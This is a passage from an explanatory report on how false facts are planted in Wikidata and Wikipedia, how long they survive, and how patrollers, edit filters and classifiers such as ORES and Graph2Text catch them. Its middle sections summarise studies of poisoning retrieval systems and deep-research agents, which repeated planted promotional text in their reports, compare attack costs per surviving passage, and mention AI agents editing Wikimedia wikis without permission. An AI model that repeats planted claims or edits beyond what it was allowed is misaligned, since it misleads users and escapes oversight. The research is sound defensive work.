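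These figures allow a rough estimate for Wikidata's weekly snapshots. If false statements lasted as long as these hoaxes, about 7 percent of those added without regard to the snapshot schedule would appear in a snapshot, mostly because 6 percent would last longer than a week. An attacker would need around 14 edits, on average, to get one into a snapshot.

False statements may well last longer than hoax articles. Kumar and colleagues distinguish hoax articles from hoax facts, which are false claims about real things. They studied only articles because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single false fact on a mostly correct page. A false value on an existing Wikidata item is a hoax fact, and it skips the check that new Wikipedia articles go through, although patrollers may still see it among the recent changes.

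The most direct way to measure this is to plant false facts and wait, which a few people have done on Wikipedia. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes a test by the professor Alexander Halavais, who expected his obscure errors to stay up for some time. One was that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Editors removed all of the errors within three hours. Given the runs in Magnus's data, they may have found one error and then checked his other edits.

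Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 of Magnus's 36 false claims and marked three as needing a source. The other 18 were untouched, including claims about Kant, Descartes, Nietzsche and Bertrand Russell. A vandal then exposed one of the 18 by accident. About 52 hours after Magnus invented a wrestling career for David Hume, somebody filled part of the article with obscene nonsense. The editor who cleaned it up noticed the wrestling claim two minutes later and asked for a source.

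Magnus (2023) repeated the test in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", while calling the original methods crude. The similarity is notable because Wikipedia had changed since the original test. *It took me years to write it* (2023), Magnus's note on the new paper, relays Jim Hendler's remark that Wikipedia altered its culture and practices to address at least some of the early worries about it.

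A longer test by Gregory Kohs had a worse result for Wikipedia. Kohs put misinformation into thirty articles over several months, and in 63 percent of cases it lasted for weeks or months, according to a summary quoted in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015). Each test had only 30 to 36 cases, so either result could be off by 15 points or more. Still, the two results are fairly consistent with each other and with the hoax data. If editors don't catch a false claim early, it may stay for a long time.

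Editors could remove Magnus's claims without knowing they were false. One removed a claim from Martin Heidegger's article because it gave undue weight to something trivial, and another told Magnus to cite a reliable source. Triviality and missing sources are weaker cues on Wikidata, where a value has no surrounding prose and often no source.

Direct measurements of survival on Wikidata are scarce. The 2017 vandalism task used 82 million human revisions from October 2012 to June 2016 and labelled 198,147 of them, about one in 400, as vandalism. That figure counts caught edits but doesn't measure how long they lasted. It also includes only edits that somebody undid with rollback, a one-click tool for reverting damaging changes, and omits those that editors corrected by hand. The "mainkra" label on Russia lasted less than an hour, but few items are as heavily used as Russia's.

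### Errors that nobody has found

Survival figures taken from corrections leave out the edits that nobody has corrected, which last longest. For Magnus's data, Anderson gives a median response time of 2 hours 15 minutes, but that figure covers only the claims that somebody dealt with. Across all 36 claims, the median is more than 45 hours, and possibly far more, since half of the claims were still untouched when the count ended.

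The hoax study has the same gap, because its 21,218 articles are only the ones that editors exposed. If another 2,000 hoaxes, a number chosen only for illustration, had lasted more than a year without being exposed, the share lasting that long would rise from 1 percent to almost 10 percent. Kumar and colleagues did find hoaxes that no editor had noticed when they ran their own detection program over Wikipedia's history.

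A sample can also overstate how long hoaxes last. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) draws on a public list of hoaxes that either went unnoticed for more than a month or received coverage in reliable media, so the average survival time from that list would be far too long for hoaxes in general.

One way around the problem is to study errors whose dates are recorded outside the site. When a journal retracts a scientific paper, the date is public, so a researcher can look for every Wikipedia article that still cites the paper, whether or not an editor has noticed. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) takes this approach. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports that less than 0.1 percent of the 1.6 million papers Wikipedia cites have been retracted, but some of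 these citations have stood for years. They have lasted even though a database lists retractions and a bot compares it with Wikipedia's citations. No such list exists for false birth dates. However, nobody planted the citations to retracted papers, and a patroller has no reason to suspect a citation that was sound when an editor added it.

Bayer (2025), in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, describes research that estimates that at least 3.3 percent of the facts in English Wikipedia conflict with something else in it. Most of these conflicts are presumably honest mistakes or outdated figures, but they show how much error can go unnoticed. A false edit that merely contradicted another page would be one of many such conflicts.

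### What experienced editors would let through

No study has openly tested how a modern poisoning attack fares against Wikipedia's patrollers, but *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) asked people with editing experience to guess. The paper describes an attack on systems that retrieve text passages for a language model. The attack starts from a real passage, changes some words so that the search still finds it, and uses a language model to add a sentence making the false claim in a matching style.

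Qian gave three volunteers, all of whom had edited Wikipedia, 150 such passages laid out as Wikipedia paragraphs, 50 from SilentRetrieval and 50 from each of two older methods. The volunteers independently judged whether each passage would probably get past a first review of new pages. They expected 78 percent of the SilentRetrieval passages to pass, compared with 34 percent for PoisonedRAG and 12 percent for a method by Zhong and colleagues that swaps words without regard to readability.

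The study also reports how long each method takes to produce a passage, so the cost formula applies directly, with the volunteers' guesses in place of p.

| Method | Computing time per passage | Expected to survive review | Computing time per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 8 minutes | 12% | 67 minutes |
| PoisonedRAG | 12 minutes | 34% | 35 minutes |
| SilentRetrieval | 15 minutes | 78% | 19 minutes |

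The most laborious method per passage comes out cheapest per survivor. An attacker who saves effort on plausibility pays for it in lost edits.

The survival figures deserve little weight. Qian calls them preliminary evidence of how plausible the passages seem, not evidence that anyone could get such text into Wikipedia. The sample is small, the volunteers may not resemble active patrollers, and the test left out the account, its edit history, the surrounding page and everything that happens after the first look. The comparison also contained no genuine passages, so it is unclear how many of those the volunteers would have passed. A separate test of 600 documents in the same paper did include genuine ones, and people flagged 14.7 percent of the SilentRetrieval documents and 7.3 percent of the ordinary ones, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

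Much of the gap between 78 and 12 percent is probably due to the difference between readable and garbled English. Editors build a Wikidata statement by choosing items and a property from a menu, so it can't be garbled in that way. A reviewer has to know the fact or look it up.

### Whether language models lower the cost

Language models make it easier to write something believable. In one of the question-answering experiments, GPT-4 made up the wrong answers, which would have taken a person some thought. Language models save little effort on a single Wikidata value, because picking a wrong college from a list is already easy. They would save more on a set of statements that have to agree with one another.

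*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) shows that an attacker may need very little text on a well-placed page. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with citations. The study tested three open systems on 176 questions in 11 topics and found that 17 to 23 percent of the pages they fetched were user-generated, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. The same few pages came up repeatedly for different questions. One system fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

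The researchers then added short promotional texts to such pages. One 12-word text recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas, and an agent called the restaurant "highly recommended" in its report. When the search returned a snippet with as few as 13 added words, the agents named the promoted item in 38 to 51 percent of their reports. When the agents read a full Reddit thread, of which the planted text made up at most 4 percent, they did so in 30 to 53 percent.

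No reader of Reddit or Wikipedia ever saw these texts. The researchers changed the search results on their way to the agent and left the live pages alone, which spared the sites but also meant that no moderator could remove anything. Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's chance as

Pr(mention) = Pr(page returned) × Pr(mention, if returned).

For an attack on a real site, the right-hand side must also be multiplied by the chance that the text is still on the page when the search happens. That chance is probably very different for a comment on an old Reddit thread than for an edit to a Wikipedia article.

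After an early version of the study received publicity, several online communities, including a forum about medical supplements, reported posts meant to influence AI answers and changed their moderation. In a simulation based on 460 questions about such supplements, changing one page led agents to recommend a made-up compound 10 percent of the time. So people do try to manipulate AI answers outside the laboratory, and the study offers some evidence that a method becomes harder to use once moderators know about it.

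There is little evidence from Wikimedia's own projects. The Wikimedia Foundation found no false facts planted by the AI agents that edited its wikis without permission, though the agents showed that software can make edits with hardly any human labour. Nobody appears to have measured whether false edits written by a language model last longer on Wikipedia or Wikidata than those written by people.

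Language models also make errors easier to find. The research that Bayer describes produced the 3.3 percent estimate using CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches Wikipedia for passages that conflict with a given claim and a person checks them. If editors widely adopted tools like this, inserting a plausible falsehood that contradicts other pages would be riskier than it is now, but the risk would not change for a falsehood about something no other page mentions.

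### Cheap targets and their reach

A lasting false fact takes the least effort to plant where few people look. According to Anderson, articles on less prominent philosophers took about twice as long to correct in Magnus's first test. But prominence was an unreliable guide in the raw data. A false claim about Kant's poetry stood for 48 hours, while the articles on the little-known Malcolm and Green were corrected in five hours because an editor who had started with Santayana's article went on to fix them.

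The number of edits needed per success also varies by language. Applying the cost formula to the snapshot estimates for other Wikipedias gives about 4 in the most exposed language, 12 at the median and 105 in the least exposed. On Wikidata, a false label in a small language may last longer because few patrollers can read it, but it reaches only the people and products that use that language, while a false value reaches those using any language.

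A false edit tends to be harder to keep in place on a popular fact, but one on an obscure fact can mislead more people if it lasts long enough. If people ask a voice assistant about a fact 1,000 times a day, a false value that stands for an hour reaches about 42 people. If someone asks about a fact every other day, a false value that stands for a year reaches about 180. The hoax data show a weak version of this tradeoff. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to be removed sooner, but the correlation was only −0.23, and the longest-lived hoaxes still collected the most views overall. Of all the hoaxes, 375 had more than 1,000 views and 24 had more than 10,000. Hoax authors often seem to want an audience from the start, since *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* finds that new hoaxes tend to follow spikes in traffic.

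Someone who wants to change one answer about one person doesn't need to edit a widely read page. In May 2005 an anonymous edit to the Wikipedia biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Hardly anyone was watching the article, and the claim stayed up until September, when a friend of Seigenthaler's came across it. Other websites that copied Wikipedia's text kept the claim for another three weeks.

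## How patrollers and classifiers find harmful edits

Wikidata publishes an edit as soon as somebody saves it, and volunteers may check it afterwards. Page protection stops some edits in advance, but only on the small share of items that have it.

### What patrollers do

Patrollers work mostly from the recent-changes page, a running list of the latest edits by people and programs. They can filter the list, for instance to show only edits by unregistered users. Editors can also keep a watchlist, which shows them changes to items they have chosen but doesn't help with items that nobody watches.

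A patroller who finds an edit acceptable can mark it as patrolled, which saves others from checking it again. Edits by users the community already trusts get the mark automatically. An edit can therefore be marked as patrolled even if nobody has looked up the fact.

Any editor can undo a bad edit or restore an earlier version of the item. Only administrators and some other trusted users have the one-click rollback tool, which removes a user's latest run of edits to a page. In *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata* (2017), Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli examined 698 reverted edits that were probably vandalism. Patrollers had used rollback for 63 percent, restored an earlier version for 15 percent, and used other methods for the rest. If an account keeps causing trouble, an administrator can block it.

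There seems to be no current public figure for how many edits people review. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* reports that the community did not review every edit, but does not give the share it reviewed. Reviewing every edit looks impractical. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata RevertRisk predictions to mediawiki.page_revert_risk_prediction_change*, an engineering log from 2026, gives an average of about five edits a second over a five-minute sample, which is at the low end of the usual range. That is about 430,000 edits a day. If people still make 48 percent of them and a patroller needs ten seconds for each, checking the human edits alone would take 576 hours a day, or 72 people working eight hours each, with no time to look up any facts.

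Patrollers save time by concentrating on editors they don't know. In a sample of 500,000 human edits from 2015, Sarabadani and colleagues found that users with special rights had made about 92 percent. Other editors had reverted only 0.26 percent of those edits, compared with 2.77 percent of ordinary edits by everyone else. Among 100 of the reverted edits by trusted users, the researchers found seven honest mistakes and no vandalism. Skipping these users is therefore sensible against casual vandals, but riskier against someone who has spent months earning a good reputation in order to misuse it.

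### Edit filters

Wikidata's edit filter, also called the Abuse Filter, compares each edit with rules that administrators write. When an edit matches a rule, the filter adds a tag that patrollers can search for. Filters of this kind can also warn the editor or block the edit.

Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2016), in *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*, counted 89 rules in Wikidata's abuse filter and measured their results on 24 million human edits from the site's first two years. The filter had tagged about 122,000 of these edits, of which 39.9 percent were vandalism. This tagged vandalism made up almost half of all the vandalism in the data.

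A later study, *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata* (Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues, 2019), covered only statements that link one item to another. The table shows how some of the rules performed on seven million edits to such statements.

| Rule | Edits tagged | Share that were vandalism |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vandalism | 1,164 | 66.1% |
| New user changing something | 14,452 | 29.8% |
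| New user removing something | 5,609 | 18.4% |
| Unexpected gender | 3,381 | 18.1% |
| Item refers to itself | 4,030 | 3.5% |
| Removal of gender | 3,408 | 2.4% |

About 72 percent of the vandalism in these edits triggered no rule. A rule can flag the removal of a person's gender without any information about the person, but it can flag the wrong town as a singer's birthplace only if it has the right one to compare.

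### Classifiers that learn from reverts

A classifier can rank the edits that no rule flags. It learns from old edits labelled good or bad, then scores each new edit by how likely it is to be bad. Patrollers can review the highest-scoring edits first, and a bot could revert edits that score above a high threshold.

The Wikidata Vandalism Corpus of 2015 contains the 24 million human edits that Heindorf and colleagues used. It labels 103,205 of them as vandalism because patrollers had rolled them back. In a hand check, 86 percent of the edits labelled vandalism were vandalism, as were about 1 percent of the others. In 70 percent of cases, the vandalized item had no other vandalism in its history, so past vandalism is a poor guide to which item vandals will choose next.

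The 2016 detector, WDVD, used 47 features of each edit. Twenty-seven described the content, such as the share of capital letters, the longest run of one repeated character, and any match with a list of 1,383 offensive English words. The other 20 described the context, including whether the user had an account, how many items they had edited, and the location of their internet address. A random forest, which combines the votes of multiple decision trees, turned the features into a score. WDVD also evaluated a user's consecutive edits to the same item together, which improved the results considerably.

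Studies of these classifiers often report two measures. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad edit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Average precision summarises the share of flagged edits that are bad across different thresholds, and it falls quickly when a model raises false alarms. WDVD scored 0.991 on AUC but only 0.491 on average precision.

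The classifier relied mostly on context. In a basic version of the random forest, the context features alone reached an average precision of 0.289, compared with 0.141 for the content features alone. The features that described statements reached just 0.005. Heindorf and colleagues also tried measuring how unusual a value was for its property, which might have caught a pop song entered as a national anthem, but this didn't improve the model. Features based on references and ranks didn't help either, because few editors used references or ranks at the time.

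Wikimedia put ORES into service in October 2015. Its developers asked Wikidata's users for typical patterns of vandalism and received about thirty. They built features that checked whether an edit had changed a person's gender, date of birth, citizenship, sports team or picture, among other things. The model also used the editor's rights, account age, and whether the editor was anonymous. Adding these facts about the editor raised average precision from 0.014 to 0.403.

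Sarabadani and colleagues estimated that patrollers could catch 89 percent of vandalism by checking 1.8 percent of human edits. The estimate is somewhat circular, because they labelled a reverted edit as vandalism only if the user was not in a trusted group, and they also gave the model information about the user's group. They acknowledged the problem and checked the model on 10,000 random edits, where they found 17 cases of vandalism, all among the 100 edits that the model scored highest. However, apart from reverted edits, they examined only about 100 edits from each lower band of scores, so they could easily have missed a few more cases.

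### The 2017 competition

For the WSDM Cup 2017, a contest at a data-mining conference, the organisers extended the corpus to 82 million edits and invited teams to submit working software. The programs had to score edits in the order they arrived, with almost no access to later edits. All five teams that finished built on WDVD's published features. The table shows the AUC of the winner, Buffaloberry, next to the older methods. The ORES row shows the result for the organisers' reconstruction of that system.

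| Detector | All edits | Names and descriptions | Statements and article links | Registered users | Unregistered users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffaloberry | 0.947 | 0.997 | 0.921 | 0.820 | 0.938 |
| WDVD | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.900 | 0.767 | 0.943 |
| ORES | 0.884 | 0.973 | 0.836 | 0.627 | 0.897 |
| Edit filter tags | 0.869 | 0.908 | 0.840 | 0.644 | 0.771 |

All the detectors were better on names and descriptions, where vandals tend to type insults or nonsense, than on statements, where they enter wrong facts. They also did worse on edits by registered users, whose vandalism the organisers found less obvious in spot checks. A poisoning edit would probably be a wrong fact from a registered account, which combines the two harder cases. Averaging the scores of all eight detectors raised the AUC only to 0.950, which suggests that the features, rather than the learning methods, limited the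 results.

One incident lowered every entrant's accuracy. On 19 June 2016, a highly reputable user made 1,287 slightly wrong edits with an automatic tool, and someone later rolled them back. The batch made up almost 12 percent of the edits labelled as vandalism in the two-month test, although it may have been an honest mistake. Without it, Buffaloberry's AUC would have been 0.988. The organisers suggested flagging users for review when their behaviour suddenly changes, whatever their reputation, which would also help if someone took over a trusted account.

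### Why most alarms are false

The competition's test period had about 10.4 million edits, of which 11,043, or about one in 950, were labeled vandalism. With an AUC of 0.947, an average of 5.3 percent of good edits, or about 550,000, score higher than a given vandalism edit.

The problem comes from the rarity of vandalism. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of vandalism and wrongly flags only 1 percent of good edits. In this test it would flag 9,939 bad edits and about 104,000 good ones, so its precision would be

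9,939 / (9,939 + 104,340) ≈ 9 percent.

In a hand-checked sample of 30,000 Wikipedia edits, about 7 percent were vandalism. At that rate, a classifier that catches 90 percent of vandalism and wrongly flags 1 percent of good edits would flag 6,300 bad edits and 930 good ones per 100,000 edits, for a precision of 87 percent. If vandalism were rarer, the same classifier would have lower precision.

The actual entrants had to choose between missing vandalism and raising false alarms. At its standard threshold, Buffaloberry caught about 2,900 of the 11,043 cases and wrongly flagged about 1,400 good edits. Another entrant, Loganberry, caught about 8,500 but wrongly flagged about 750,000. WDVD had the highest precision, but a bot that reverted everything it flagged would have missed 85 percent of the vandalism, and 22 percent of its reverts would have been wrong. For this reason, Wikidata has mostly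 used classifiers to sort edits for people to review.

### Graph2Text, from edit to score

Graph2Text, a system Trokhymovych and colleagues published in 2025, looks more closely than the older models did at what an edit changes. Their example is the 2017 edit to Bulgaria's item, number 593195479 in the page history. This confirms that somebody vandalised the item, but it doesn't document how the false anthem got from there to Siri.

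The system compares the item before and after the edit and lists everything the edit added, removed or changed. It then turns each difference into text by replacing identifiers with English labels. For the Bulgarian edit, the result would read something like "change: Bulgaria, anthem, Mila Rodino, Despacito". About 9 percent of identifiers had no English label, and the system replaced these with "unknown". Edits to names and descriptions are already text, so the system only adds a word for the type of change.

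Next, a multilingual language model scores each line. The researchers started with a version of BERT, a fairly small model from 2018 that Google had trained on about 100 languages, and trained it further on Wikidata edits and their reverts. They treated each change within an edit as a separate training example and gave it the whole edit's label. To score a new edit, the system averages the model's scores for its changes. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, a log of the work to put the system into service, shows that the working version also uses the highest score for each kind of change, which makes it harder for several good changes to hide a bad one.

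Finally, a second model, built from decision trees, combines these scores with facts about the edit and its author, such as the age of the account and the time since the item's previous edit. It outputs the probability that somebody will revert the edit.

The training and test data came from edits that people made through Wikidata's ordinary interface between September 2021 and September 2023. The researchers kept the last three months for testing. They excluded self-reverts and edit wars, which made up 57.7 percent of all reverted edits. The table compares the results on the test data.

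| Model | AUC | Share of edits to check to catch 99% of reverted edits |
|---|---|---|
| ORES | 0.859 | 55% |
| Facts about the edit and editor only | 0.880 | 45% |
| Content of the edit only | 0.876 | 40% |
| Graph2Text | 0.924 | 29% |

The content-only model did about as well as the one that used only facts about the edit and editor, whereas ORES was nearly useless without information about the editor.

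For 100,000 edits, the saving depends on how much bad material patrollers want to catch:

| Share of reverted edits caught | Checks with ORES | Checks with Graph2Text |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| 99% | 55,000 | 29,000 |

When the goal is to catch 99 percent of bad edits, Graph2Text saves patrollers 26,000 checks, or about 72 hours at ten seconds each. Most of the remaining checks go toward finding the last few bad edits. About 6,200 of every 100,000 edits in the test data were reverted, so raising the share caught from 90 to 99 percent takes 20,000 more checks to find about 560 more bad edits, or one for every 36 checks.

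Reverted edits are much rarer on the live site than in the researchers' data, which included every reverted edit but only a sample of the others, to give the model enough bad examples. If only one edit in 500 were bad and the scores were otherwise the same, patrollers would check about 24,500 of 100,000 edits to catch 198 of the 200 bad ones, or about 124 edits for each bad one they found.

An experienced editor judged 1,000 edits and gave a clear "keep" or "revert" to 755 of them. On these, Graph2Text had an AUC of 0.932 and ORES had an AUC of 0.885. To catch 99 percent of the bad edits, patrollers would have had to check 30 percent of the edits with Graph2Text and 41 percent with ORES. Graph2Text's advantage over ORES was smaller here than on the revert data.

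Graph2Text does not convert changes to ranks or qualifiers into text, although rank can decide which value outside users receive. Because the training data came from the ordinary interface, the system was not trained on edits made with batch tools, which have accounted for a majority of human edits.

### What is running now

In November 2025, Wikimedia's engineers began putting Graph2Text on Lift Wing, the foundation's service for running machine-learning models, where the older ORES models were still running. Wikimedia Enterprise had requested Graph2Text for a new Wikidata product. Since April 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise has supplied the model's score to its customers along with the data.

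On 15 July 2026, the engineers opened a public stream that gives a score for each new Wikidata edit. The model had been answering half of its requests within 0.4 seconds, but the extra load soon slowed the service for Wikimedia Enterprise, and by 6 August the engineers had added a third running copy of the model. The stream is described in the log as a source for analysts and for services that act on the scores, with no mention of the lists that patrollers use, so it is unclear how many patrollers see the new scores. Trokhymovych and colleagues had written that Wikidata's editors should test and discuss the system before it went into use.

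In a test during the installation, the engineers switched from a stored list of item names to looking up the current names. The scores of three out of six test edits changed, and one rose from 0.05 to 0.44. An edit's score therefore depends partly on what other items are called at the time of scoring.

### The edits that nobody reverted

All of these models learn from reverts, so a false statement that nobody noticed enters the training data as an example of a good edit. The tests have the same gap, so if a model flagged that statement, the test would count it as a false alarm.

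An earlier classifier for Freebase had a similar weakness. According to Sarabadani and colleagues, it treated a contribution as probably good if it had survived for four weeks. A false fact that lasted that long would have trained the classifier to accept others like it.

Nobody knows how many such edits there are. The WSDM Cup organisers estimated that Wikidata had about 800,000 missed cases by then, four times as many as the corpus labelled, based on a finding that about 1 percent of unreverted edits were vandalism. This estimate is rough because it rests on about ten cases from a hand check of 1,000 unreverted edits. It also includes some vandalism that editors had fixed without using rollback. Sarabadani and colleagues found 17 cases among 10,000 edits, which suggests a much lower total of about 140,000 across 82 million edits, including the ones that patrollers caught.

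If the higher estimate is right, a test result can be very misleading. Suppose a model finds 99 percent of the 198,147 labelled cases and none of the missed ones. The test would report that it catches 99 percent of vandalism, but the true share would be

(0.99 × 198,147) / (198,147 + 800,000) ≈ 20 percent.

A real model would do better than that, because some of the missed edits are probably crude ones that went unnoticed on a busy day. The model is worst at detecting edits that look right to a person, which are the ones a poisoner would try to make.

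Expert labels help only partly. The experienced editor could recognise some harmful edits that nobody had reverted, but would probably mark a careful false edit "keep" or "not sure", and the researchers left the 245 "not sure" edits out of the comparison.

Graph2Text could hardly detect the swap of Douglas Adams's Cambridge college for its Oxford namesake. If both colleges have the English label "St John's College", the text is the same before and after the edit. Adding each item's short description would distinguish the colleges, but the model would still need information about where Adams studied. It could get this from other data, and the WSDM Cup organisers suggested borrowing methods that predict missing facts, as graph embeddings do. But attackers can choose false facts that fit well with the existing data, as in the ROAR attack.

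The 2015 and 2016 corpora were hard for outsiders to manipulate because their labels relied on rollback, which only trusted users have. Graph2Text also counts other kinds of revert. This lets it learn from bad edits that patrollers removed by other means, but it probably also lets any editor's revert influence the training data. The researchers reduced this risk by removing edit wars. They acknowledged that publishing their code and data could help people design edits that get past the system, but judged that letting others inspect and improve it was more important.

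### Suspicion of newcomers

A classifier that relies on who made an edit also penalises honest newcomers. In an example from Heindorf and colleagues (2019), WDVD gave a vandalism score of 0.0908 when an anonymous user entered Cologne as the German politician Guido Westerwelle's place of death. When a registered user entered the same statement, the score was 0.0001, about 900 times lower.

They then compared the average scores of good edits by anonymous and registered users:

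| Detector | Anonymous score ÷ registered score | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDVD | 310.7 | 0.990 | 0.547 |
| ORES | 133.1 | 0.965 | 0.434 |
| Edit filter tags | 69.2 | 0.924 | 0.302 |
| FAIR-S | 11.9 | 0.963 | 0.316 |
| FAIR-E | 5.6 | 0.865 | 0.177 |

The ratios look extreme partly because registered users' scores are so close to zero. They also reflect a real difference: 9 percent of anonymous edits in the data were vandalism, compared with 0.03 percent of registered users' edits. Some of the labels were also wrong, and when the researchers rechecked a sample by hand, WDVD's ratio fell to about 143. But an anonymous editor who corrects a date in good faith still starts with a much higher score than a registered user who makes the same correction.

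The last two rows are the study's own models, which use no information about the user. FAIR-E uses the kinds of links that the items in a statement already have, so it can learn that "occupation" goes well with "actor" and that entering Steve Jobs as an animal is strange. FAIR-S adds features such as how many people have edited the item. FAIR-S kept most of WDVD's AUC, but its average precision was more than 40 percent lower than WDVD's, so it would be a poor basis for automatic reverts. Making an existing model fairer after training worked about as well. When the researchers lowered WDVD's scores for anonymous users until its ratio was 11.8, its average precision was 0.340.

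Human patrollers showed a similar bias against anonymous users. An annotator judged 2,000 edits, half of which patrollers had rolled back, without seeing who had made them. Patrollers had wrongly reverted 145 of the 1,103 good edits. Anonymous users had made 103 of those 145, compared with about 17 expected if user status had made no difference. The odds that patrollers had reverted a good edit were about 100 times higher for anonymous users. Because half of the sample was rolled-back edits, it can show this gap but not how often patrollers wrongly revert edits across the site. The gap widened between 2012 and 2014.

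These two biases can reinforce each other. Patrollers revert more good edits by anonymous users, a classifier trained on those reverts rates anonymous users' edits as more suspect, and so patrollers see more of them.

Trokhymovych and colleagues measured fairness by how many times more often a model flags anonymous edits than registered ones, which is not comparable with the ratios above. The ratio was 5.69 for ORES, 4.43 for Graph2Text and 2.07 for their content-only model. It counts bad edits as well as good ones, so part of the gap is justified. The content-only model was the fairest they tested, but patrollers using it would have to check 40,000 of 100,000 edits to catch 99 percent of the bad ones. The researchers chose Graph2Text, which would require checking 11,000 fewer.

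Unfair reverts can weaken Wikidata's defences over time. Studies of Wikimedia's projects have found that newcomers whose edits get reverted are more likely to leave, and some of them might otherwise have gone on to watch obscure items. Relying on an editor's record also helps a patient poisoner, who can build up a good record and get the same low risk score as an honest volunteer. Heindorf and colleagues suggested hiding editors' names from patrollers so that they would judge only the content. Patrollers could then no longer skim past the edits of people they trust, so checking the same number of edits would take longer.

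## What sources, rules and edit histories reveal about a statement

A classifier has few signals for detecting a plausible false value added by an established account. Other evidence for checking a Wikidata statement includes its references, the rules for its property and the record of every change to it.

Suppose the Wikidata item for Ivan Dimov, a fictional former mayor of a small Bulgarian village, gives his year of birth as 1961, with a reference to the municipality's website. Somebody changes the year to 1951 and changes nothing else. Either year is plausible for a man who died in 2019, and few people visit the page.

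Researchers call the record of a fact's origin its provenance. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) defines this as who asserted the fact, from what source, when and how they produced it, and under which conditions it holds. On Wikidata, editors supply the references, but the software records the account and time of every edit. An attacker can leave out a reference or invent one, but every edit they save is added to the page history.

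### How many statements have a source

Under Wikidata's guidelines, nearly every statement should have a reference. The exceptions are common knowledge (the sun is a star), facts for which the subject is its own source (a book's author is named in the book), and identifiers that anyone can look up in an outside catalogue. A birth year needs a reference. Wikidata is meant to record what sources claim, so two conflicting birth years can both be listed if each has a source.

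*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) sampled a random fifth of the items in an April 2020 snapshot. Of the 196 million statements in the sample, 77 percent had at least one reference. *RQSS*, a more recent scoring system for Wikidata's references, puts the share at over 73 percent. The two may have counted differently, so the difference doesn't show that coverage has fallen.

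In 2026, Wikimedia Deutschland began work on an official monthly measure of how often statements have references when their property requires one. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reference Completeness of Wikidata's Data*, the project had data only for May when it started, and the log includes no percentage.

The average for all of Wikidata is a poor guide to any one subject, because many statements share a reference. Amaral and colleagues found that one reference to an astronomical catalogue supported more than 1.5 million statements. Many of the other references pointed to databases of genes and scientific papers. Bots can add such references in bulk, but there is no database of village mayors for them to import.

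Some references only record that an editor or bot copied the value from another Wikimedia project, usually Wikipedia. Two reference properties mark such copies, and each appeared in about 5 percent of distinct references, mostly with no other source. The share of statements that rely on these references could be higher or lower, because many statements can share one reference. A single reference to the Cebuano Wikipedia covered more than 700,000 statements. In a smaller sample, Wikipedia accounted for 41 percent of Japanese references, 33 percent of Spanish ones and 28 percent of Portuguese ones.

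A reference to Wikipedia can also be circular, because many Wikipedia infoboxes take their values from Wikidata. If Dimov's reference pointed to such an article, a reader who followed it after the edit would find 1951 there too.

### Whether the source supports the claim

For *Provenance Information in a Collaborative Knowledge Graph* (2017), Piscopo, Kaffee and colleagues paid workers to check a sample of 2,586 references to English-language websites. The workers searched each page for the statement's subject, then its property, then its value. They also classified the authors and publishers by type, and the researchers used Wikidata's policy to decide which types counted as authoritative. Government agencies and universities did, while online shops, political organisations and self-published pages did not.

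Of these references, 61 percent were both relevant and authoritative. Of the references people added, 90 percent were relevant, compared with about 44 percent of those added by bots, although one table in the paper gives 30 percent for bots. Much of the difference probably came from a single US Census file, which a fifth of the sample cited and whose address had since begun redirecting to a page without the data. Those references may well have been good when a bot added them.

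Amaral and colleagues tested 385 references in each of six languages and found that 92 percent were relevant and 67 percent authoritative. The authoritative share ranged from about 43 percent for Swedish to 95 percent for Dutch. They sampled only references with working links, which were 87 percent of those for which they could find a web address. Allowing for the dead links, roughly 79 percent of references could be opened and supported their statement. This is a loose estimate because the sample gave all six languages equal weight.

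Links to the Wikipedia page from which somebody had copied the value supported the statement most often, 98 percent of the time, but they weren't the most trustworthy references. Direct links to outside sources supported the statement 90 percent of the time. References that named a source without linking to a specific page did so only 26 percent of the time, often because the workers couldn't find the relevant passage.

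In Dimov's case, the edit changed the year but not the reference, which still leads to a page that lists 1961. Anyone who opens the link will see the mismatch, but a count of sourced statements still includes this one, and automatic grades for references may not change either. *RQSS* grades references on 34 measures and found an average score of 0.58 out of 1. Three of the measures are whether links work, whether they use a secure connection and whether the reference has the right format, and the edit would not change how Dimov's reference scores on these.

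The paid workers in these studies opened the links because that was their job, but patrollers who have only seconds for each edit often won't. An attacker could also replace the reference with a real book that doesn't contain the fact, or with a book that doesn't exist. Language models often invent references even when no one intends to deceive. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) classified 24,518 responses to requests for medical references. In 55.4 percent of them, a search of bibliographic databases did not find the title, and only 30.9 percent gave a real paper with a working identifier. Looking up the title would expose most invented references, but it wouldn't show whether a real book mentions Dimov's birth.

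### Checking sources automatically

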